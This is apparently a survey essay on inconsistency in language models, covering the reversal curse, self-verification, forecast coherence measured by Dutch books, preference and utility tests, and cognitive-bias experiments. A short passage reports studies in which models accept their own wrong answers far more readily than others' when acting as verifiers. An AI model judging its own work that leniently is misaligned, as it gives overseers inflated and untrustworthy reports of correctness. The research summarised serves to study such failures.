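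Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways. The largest version of the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

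The failure occurred with facts that a model had learned in training. A model such as GPT-4 could easily reverse a sentence in the prompt, so logic wasn't the obstacle. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with experiments on artificial data. When the training text contained facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions, which suggests that the failure comes from word order in the training text rather than an inability to understand inverse relations.

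Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For those parent-child pairs, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

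Not all of these failures are contradictions. If a model names Tom Cruise's mother but doesn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it has a gap in its knowledge. It contradicts itself only if it names someone else as her son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, knowing that Canberra is a city isn't enough to determine which city to name when asked for one.

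Newer models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage and asking it to supply the missing name or date. Among stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

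In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could choose the right answer from the options but sometimes failed to produce it without them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the association is present in both directions and that the difficulty lies in recall. Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from training text that gives more facts in both orders. If so, a model that learns a new fact in one order could still fail to answer the reverse question.

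### Models that reject their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of inconsistency. A model that called everything correct would never reject its own answer, so some tasks ask for a wrong answer as well as a right one, and others have the model choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4's judgments were consistent with its answers 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its consistency was 95% on factual questions but only 62% on arithmetic puzzles that needed planning.

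*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tested whether models apply concepts consistently. A model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then judged in a new conversation whether the text was an example. The score is twice the share of judgments that disagreed with what the model had meant to write, so 0 means no disagreements and random guessing would score about 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.09.

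Even when DeepSeek-R1 had defined a concept correctly, it misclassified about 24% of the examples that people had prepared, so its low score didn't mean that it understood the concepts.

More recent studies have found the opposite problem: models accept their own mistakes too readily. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepts 20% of another model's wrong answers (odds of 1 to 4), then odds four times as high (1 to 1) mean it accepts half of its own.

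*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a related pattern in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, but it was worst at catching errors in its own work. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so these may have been harder to spot, a difference the medical study adjusted for. A model that approves its own wrong answers will do well on a test of agreement with itself, so a high score is poor evidence that the answers are right.

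Some researchers compare the probability that a model gives to an answer with its later yes-or-no judgment of that answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that an unlikely answer need not be one the model considers wrong. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but anyone asked for an example is far more likely to say helium. They correct for this by also asking for a wrong answer:

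corrected score = log P(answer, when asked for a right one) − log P(answer, when asked for a wrong one).

Suppose the model gives helium a probability of .5 when asked for a right answer and .001 when asked for a wrong one, and gives oganesson .0005 and .000001. Both answers are 500 times as likely when the model is asked for a right one, so they get the same corrected score. The correction depends on how well the model follows the unusual request for a wrong answer.

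Models can also confirm two rival answers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a plant that cures a made-up disease, and then on a changed version. The models gave the new answer to an open-ended question, but when asked about each answer separately, they often confirmed both. The training text had never said that the old answer was false. Confirming both might be reasonable for a cure, since a disease can have two, but it would be an error for a question with only one right answer, such as who is the current prime minister. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters.

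### Checks on answers that people cannot verify

Fluri and colleagues wanted tests that people could still use if AI systems become better than them at some task. People will then no longer be able to grade the systems' answers, but they may still be able to see that two answers can't both be right.

Researchers used Leela Chess Zero as a test case because, although it is not a language model, chess programs play far better than any human. They gave it positions without pawns and then rotated or mirrored the board, which can't affect who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the program's evaluations of the original and the changed board differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. A beginner could recognise these mistakes. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

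For language models they used forecasts, where the truth isn't known yet. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals don't go backwards over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

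Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks such as Bayes' rule may keep finding errors as models improve, but their scoring probably exaggerates the contrast with simpler checks. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the difference between the two products that should be equal, so a gap of 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation, while the negation test required a gap of 20 points. They also repeated identical questions and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test.

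The same method found a worse kind of error in GPT-3.5's bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been longer or more serious. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, though people may disagree about who should get bail.

This case for consistency checks seems sound, within limits. The checks can expose an error that no human expert could find by looking at one answer, but they can't show that a system is correct, because its answers may be consistent and still false. Fluri and colleagues expect failures to become rare in stronger systems, so testers may have to search for them deliberately. In chess, such a search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

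In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting test to ten rules. One is that the chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, must equal the chance of both. They counted a check as failed if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. O1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction websites. This doesn't show that it was worse than GPT-4, whose 10.9% came from different questions and a much more lenient threshold.

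### Guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence

Checking one rule at a time can miss a contradiction that involves several rules together. In an experiment published in September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar checked a whole set of forecasts at once by looking for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair according to the forecasts but together lose money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, such a set of bets exists exactly when the forecasts are inconsistent.

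The researchers gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, and the model answered to four decimal places. The sample had 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025.

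As before, the arbitrage profit is the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make per unit staked, here by buying or selling tickets on the 14 events.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. With tickets that pay $100, a bettor buys the two narrow ranges and sells the wide one:

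| Ticket | Price | Profit if −1 to 0 | Profit if 0 to 1 | Profit if outside both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "−1 to 0" | $40.00 | $60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40.00 |
| Buy "0 to 1" | $38.33 | −$38.33 | $61.67 | −$38.33 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" | $81.67 | −$18.33 | −$18.33 | $81.67 |
| Total | | $3.34 | $3.34 | $3.34 |

The tickets have a total face value of $300, so the arbitrage profit is 3.34/300, or 0.0111. This case was unusually incoherent for GPT-OSS-120B, for which the average profit was 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only 6. Rounding to four decimals could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

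Across the 15 models, the average ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models ran at their default reasoning settings, and the ranking might change if they reasoned for longer.

Paleka and colleagues also measure incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but their bettor trades with a market whose prices respond logarithmically. This measure penalizes an error more when it is near 0% or 100%. For example, probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation add up to 10 points too many, and 89% and 1% add up to 10 points too few. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, while the logarithmic version gives about 0.01 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

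### Linked events, grouped questions and irrelevant notes

After comparing models, Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions, but only for GPT-OSS-120B, which received 345,500 of the study's 365,100 queries. The effects below may differ in other models or for subjects other than stock returns.

Incoherence grew when questions linked two stocks, for example by asking for the chance that both would fall sharply. This was partly inevitable because adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The researchers therefore compared linked sets, in which a group of joint events added up to one of the simpler events, with sets of the same size that lacked this link. The profit was 0.001 higher in the linked sets for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days.

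Irrelevant notes had a larger effect. The researchers added a sentence from the user requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Incoherence rose most, up to roughly tenfold, when the user expressed optimism or when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but offered a gut feeling of about 70%.

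The gut feeling probably pulled every answer toward 70%. If the model would have said 40% for an event and 60% for its negation, moving each a tenth of the way toward 70% gives 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. The optimistic user might conceivably know something about the stock, but the model's answers should still have been consistent.

Telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell into each range lowered incoherence. But adding a recent headline about the company raised it considerably, as did telling the model to count the returns in each range and then apply judgment.

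The incoherence nearly disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one message, but merely putting questions together didn't cause this. Pairing each event with its opposite made the forecasts more coherent, while pairing less closely connected events made them less coherent. The model seems able to apply the rules of probability when it can see which answers have to fit together. In ordinary use, however, the linked questions may come from different people.

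### Is uncertainty the cause?

Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness isn't the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical on all five runs and averaging helped little. Goldstein, by contrast, attributes incoherence to spread-out token probabilities.

The paper's own example suggests another possible explanation, which is that the model miscounted. The three probabilities are exact sixtieths (24/60, 23/60 and 49/60), and the prompt listed 60 returns. The model had probably counted how many returns fell into each range and got 49 for the wide range, although its other two counts add up to 47. A counting error would also explain why supplying the counts made the forecasts more coherent.

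Such slips could be random even though averaging hardly helped. Suppose the model gives 24/60 and 23/60 for the narrow ranges every time, and for the wide range gives 47/60 on four runs and 49/60 on the fifth. The fifth run has a profit of 0.0111 and the others have none, so the mean profit is 0.0022. Averaging the forecasts first gives 0.7900 for the wide range and the same profit of 0.0022, whereas keeping the most common answer would have removed the error.

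There were probably enough varying answers for this to matter. If the 5% of questions with varying answers were scattered evenly, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Goldstein's explanation still fails for GPT-OSS-120B, because a miscount isn't a coherent hypothesis about the stock, but the claim that the incoherence is mostly systematic becomes weaker. The researchers asked the other 14 models each question only once, so spread-out probabilities could still be responsible for those models' larger incoherence.

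Dragonevskiy's explanation is that training never compares a model's answers across contexts, which is compatible with either kind of error. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their probabilities were already close to coherent within one question format. But betting against these models across formats, or on a claim and its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

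### Coherence and accuracy

Zhu and Griffiths, whom Andrews and Sarkar cite, reported incoherent probability judgments in language models in 2024. Researchers have since asked whether incoherence can reveal which forecasters are inaccurate before anyone knows the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar could calculate an arbitrage profit even for forecasts about a single day's return ten years ahead.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. All 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so even an excellent forecaster couldn't have scored much better than the rest. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy.

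Some of this correlation is mathematically necessary. Dragonevskiy, extending an older theorem, proves that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. For Mistral Small 3.2, this correction would improve the Brier score by at least about 0.003, whatever the stocks did, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models. More capable models may also be better at both tasks, and some of the newer ones may have seen the sample period in training, which would help their accuracy.

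Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship between consistency and accuracy depends on the rule being tested. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score in their two sets of questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so in the second set the forecasters that broke the rule less tended to be less accurate. The tests covered a small number of forecasters built on models from 2024.

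They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting its answer to each question to fit its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the linked questions but not a better score on each one. In the Oslo example, the correction changes 70% for rain and 45% for no rain to 62.5% and 37.5%. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.293 to 0.281, but the forecast for rain alone is worse.

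Forecasts can also be coherent for bad reasons. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything would pass their negation and rewording checks. Dragonevskiy found that a 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent on many questions because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0% or 100%.

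## Choice experiments taken from economics and psychology

A preference for tea over coffee can't be proved wrong the way a forecast can, so researchers who study a model's choices mostly test whether those choices are consistent with each other. The basic requirement is transitivity, which means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If this always holds, and the chooser can compare every pair, all the options fit into a single ranking. Circular preferences make such a ranking impossible and can expose the chooser to a money pump.

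### Choices from a budget

Economists can also work out preferences from what someone buys. Suppose a shopper has $12 a week to spend on tea and cake:

| | Price of a tea | Price of a cake | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 teas, 5 cakes | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 teas, 2 cakes | $9 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $3 left for extra tea and cake, so buying the first basket shows a preference for it. The week 2 purchase shows the opposite preference. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such contradictions, including those involving a longer chain of purchases. As Andrews explains, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices obeys the axiom if and only if some utility function, which gives every basket a number, would produce them.

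An efficiency index measures how badly the choices break the axiom by how far a researcher must shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. With $9 instead of $12, the shopper could only just afford the other basket and might be indifferent between the two, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75. Fully consistent choices score 1, but so can choices whose violation depends on a basket that costs exactly the whole budget.

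Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tasks like this in 2023, covering risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to Andrews, its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. This score is now mainly of historical interest. The test was also limited, with only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. A chooser can score a perfect 1 by always spending half the money on each good, or by always buying whichever good is cheaper. With more than two goods, a chain of choices can be contradictory even when no two of them contradict each other, so a test with more goods can reveal contradictions that can't occur here. Andrews also cites later work in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

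### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a ranking of much more varied outcomes. They wrote 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

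P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The function Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 for x and 0 for the other option, and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time. The closer such predictions are to the model's actual choices, the more the model's preferences resemble a single ranking with some noise.

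The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that models develop value systems of their own.

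### Averaging over the order of the options

Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first but only 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%. The analysis then records a mild preference for A, even though the model's favourite depends on the order.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) treated the two presentation orders separately. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each of a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, and asked which violation was worse. Each set covered all 21 pairs of principles at one level of severity and in one order. With six levels of severity and two orders, there were 12 sets per model and 60 in total.

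The models' more likely answers were consistent with a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. The model also gave every answer a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of those 36, and 6 of those 8 sets were GPT-5.2's. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles of preference that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

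The scoring explains much of the gap between the 40% of sets without a ranking and the 1% rate of circles reported by Mazeika and colleagues. A set fails if one or more of its 35 triples form a circle, so if circles occurred independently in 1.5% of triples, about 41% of sets would fail. Random choices would produce a complete ranking in only about one set in 400.

The order effect is harder to dismiss. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a complete ranking. These four rankings were almost identical, but they matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging, which seems right about the exact rankings. The general tendency to rank physical harm near the top has more support, because physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings from single sets. That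 tendency may still reflect how serious the examples were, since people had rated the cases of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty.

Averaging a model's choices across both orders of the options is also defensible. A forced choice gives the model no way to express indifference, so it may pick by position when the options are nearly tied, as a person might always tick the first box. The average is then close to 50%, which correctly describes a tie.

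Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some support for this. They had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between investment portfolios with a stated return and risk, without writing out any reasoning. When the two portfolios were identical, most models picked the same letter almost every time. When one had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Between 85.7% and 100% of the scored triples contained no circular preferences. However, Buchanan and Foster had corrected these choices for position, and portfolios described by only two numbers are easy to rank with a simple formula. Moral violations are harder to compare, so near-ties may be more common among them.

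The models did worse on another test in the same experiment. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others, which shouldn't affect the choice between those two. A score of 1 means the odds between the original pair stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three, for example from 3:1 to 1:1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.503 and GPT-4o 0.301. A change in the odds reverses the favourite only when the original choice was fairly close, so the models' rankings were steadier than the strength of their preferences.

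### Better and worse versions of one outcome

A model may rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond strangely when one of them improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Their laboratory, MINT, gives an example in a summary with the same title. The original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes", the weakest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the strongest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

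The model then chose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death, 20 times. As the happiness grows stronger, the model should never pick it less often. GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open model, did so at two of the six steps. The table gives the share of all such seven-step series in which the figure never fell:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
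| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 model settings was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the stronger one 97.3% of the time, so they could distinguish better versions from worse ones. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best. Ajayi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that coherence simply grows with scale, though they note that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

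The score has two weaknesses. It counts a fall from 95% to 90% as a failure, even though the model still prefers the same option and its preferences don't form a circle. A model that ignores the differences also gets a perfect score, because a flat line never falls. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of the series, compared with an average of 77% across all settings. Its lead in the table may therefore come partly from its choices depending little on how good the outcome was. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but made reliable trends less common, so some of their gain may have the same cause.

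### The same choice inside different tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed the same across these conditions, and most of the changes were among similar outcomes.

Exchange rates were much less stable. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated these by fitting the utility of N units of something, such as lives saved in one country, as

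U(N) = a ln N + b.

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Solving for N gives exp((U − b)/a), so a small change in utility can change N a lot. If a is 0.5, adding 0.45 to the utility multiplies N by about 2.5. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47. Anyone reporting a figure like "ten lives to one" should therefore also describe the task in which the model made its choices.

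A writer may have good reasons to choose different examples for Reddit and for a school essay, so not all of these shifts break invariance. But Trhlik and colleagues also had models compare countries, and some of the questions had factual answers that don't depend on what someone is writing. When asked which of two countries had the higher life expectancy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different patterns of answers in 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts.

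Even a perfectly stable ranking might not reveal what motivates a model to act. The essay *Do LLMs have desires* argues that people show their values by working for what they want, while a choice between two sentences gives a model no chance to do that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that we can infer little from a system's coherence about which goals it will pursue.

### Four axioms of rational choice

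Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a test for each:

| Axiom | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | Swap the options and see whether the choice stays the same |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't form circles | Ask about every pair among three options |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is as good as the middle one | Offer $20, or a chance of $30 with $10 otherwise, and raise the chance from 0% to 100%; the model should switch only once |
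| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change the choice | Compare $30 with $20, then give both a 33% chance of paying $10 instead |

According to Andrews, violations were widespread but shrank substantially when models reasoned before answering. The models Tak and colleagues name were small and open, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3.

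This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it seems to, because their most coherent models were much larger. They also averaged the answers over both orders of each pair, while Tak and colleagues counted it as a violation if the answer changed with the order. Reasoning has since also helped larger models, with GLM-4.5-Hybrid as an exception, but the weaknesses of Ajayi and colleagues' score apply to that evidence.

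The four tests can measure arithmetic and comprehension as well as preference. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model could fail them through poor arithmetic, in which case reasoning would help by improving the arithmetic. Small models can also misunderstand the question. When Qwen3 had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should respond "Indifferent", then answered "B".

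Tak and colleagues also compared the prices at which models would buy and sell everyday objects. People usually ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug, which psychologists call the endowment effect. All the models tested did the reverse. Qwen3 would pay an average of $7.89 but sell for $5.17, so a trader could repeatedly buy from it at the lower price and sell back at the higher one, making $2.72 each time. A trader couldn't do this with people who show the endowment effect, because they ask for more than they would pay.

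### Classic reasoning problems

Other researchers borrow problems on which people are known to go wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 tasks, including the Linda problem, and asked each task ten times. They separated wrong answers that matched a known human bias from other wrong answers:

| Model | Correct answer and reasoning | Wrong in the human way | Wrong in another way |
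|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% |

The remaining answers were mostly correct but had faulty reasoning. All seven models made more unhuman errors than humanlike ones. In one puzzle, for instance, Google's Bard worked out that two letters had to be turned over but named only one in its answer. The same model could also answer correctly on one run and illogically on the next. All seven models are now old, and Llama 2 70B left 42% of the tasks unanswered.

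Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, small models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting human answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. A human-like bias on such questions can be a sign of progress, because a model has to understand the question fairly well to give the tempting answer.

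### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that newer and larger models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, but their answers about preferences became more like those of humans. Most of the belief questions have a correct answer in probability theory. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, Claude 3 Haiku three times, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times.

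One of the preference questions comes in two versions:

| | Money received first | Gamble | Certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $1,000 | 50% chance of winning $1,000 | Win $500 |
| Version 2 | $2,000 | 50% chance of losing $1,000 | Lose $500 |

Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the certain $1,500 in the first version and the gamble in the second. Someone who cared only about the final amount would make the same choice in both.

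Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment that fits this, in which fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback introduced or strengthened several human biases. But six questions are too few to establish a trend, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The reasoning version of Qwen3 tested by Tak and colleagues showed little loss aversion and usually chose the option with the highest expected payoff, so preferences may not have continued to become more human in models trained to reason.

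### Moral dilemmas and attitudes

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so their advice could depend on how the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?".

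It is debatable whether the first bias is an error, because many philosophers hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing one. The second bias is clearly an error, whatever the right moral view is.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, like people, shifts its opinion to match what it has just written. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion moved toward the essay's position, and moved much further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which side to argue. Psychologists attribute such changes in people to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion.

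A simpler explanation for a model is that the essay is part of its context, and a text that praises someone usually continues with praise. The effect of apparent choice is harder to explain, but a model could have learned from its training text that people who volunteer to praise a politician usually mean it. The change still breaks invariance, since writing an essay on request provides no new evidence about Putin.

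### Famous questions and tests made for people

Many of these problems appear in textbooks along with the usual mistake and the correct answer. A model may therefore pass because it has memorised the solution, or repeat the human mistake because its training data described it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Binz and Schulz in which GPT-3 did as well as people or better on such tasks, but much worse after small changes to the wording. In Humanity's First Exam, some models were given an altered puzzle and solved the familiar version instead. New questions with the same structure reduce this problem, although a model may still recognise the type of question.

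Tests designed for people can also measure something different in a model. Some researchers want separate tests for people and machines, so that superficial differences aren't mistaken for a lack of ability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that human tests are appropriate because language models are meant to produce human-like language. Their argument is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the same rule of probability applies to both people and models.

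The reply is less convincing for questionnaires. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models scored as more rational overall. But part of that score came from questionnaires about reflecting on one's thoughts and controlling one's emotions, and a model can describe itself as thoughtful without choosing more consistently. The benchmark also counts betraying a partner as rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but rewards cooperation in its section on groups. Both standards are useful, but the overall score doesn't correspond to either.

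### Is a framing effect always an error?

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a reader different information. An existing policy has been tried, and replacing it takes time and money. A model that supports a policy more strongly when it is described as existing than when it is described as a new proposal may be responding to these differences. The experiment could show an error only if both versions stated the policy's record and the time and money needed for a change.

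This excuse is weaker for the gamble in Bini and colleagues' experiment because the prompt gives all the amounts. Even there, a person who finds loss itself unpleasant might reasonably mind a $500 loss more than a missed $500 gain. That person violates the usual version of expected utility theory, which counts only final wealth, but could still have consistent preferences about gains and losses. An adviser managing someone else's money seems to have little reason to treat the two versions differently, unless the client shares that dislike of losses.

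### Which findings hold for 2026 models

The conjunction fallacy, the best-known reasoning error, has largely disappeared from recent models. *OptimismBench* (2026) used 50 items to test whether models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, as people do in the Linda problem. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this error, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

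The same models failed a less famous test of probability much more often. It checked whether their estimates moved in the right direction as the strength of a cause changed. When the models were tested in English, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way, including 29% for Opus 4.6. The models may have done better on the Linda problem because they were familiar with it, but the second test may also be harder.

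In preference tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices between portfolios were also rarely circular, and reasoning improved the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on graded outcomes. Chen's budget experiment, Bini and colleagues' contrast between beliefs and preferences, and the essay experiment are all based on tests of models from 2024 or earlier.

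## Observations of chatbots in use: answers that change with the day, the language and the user's objections

The company that runs a chatbot gives the language model a system prompt, often lets it search the web, sometimes supplies notes from earlier conversations, and replaces the model from time to time. Any of these can change the answer even when the user repeats a question word for word, and auditors can rarely tell which one did.

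### The same question on different days

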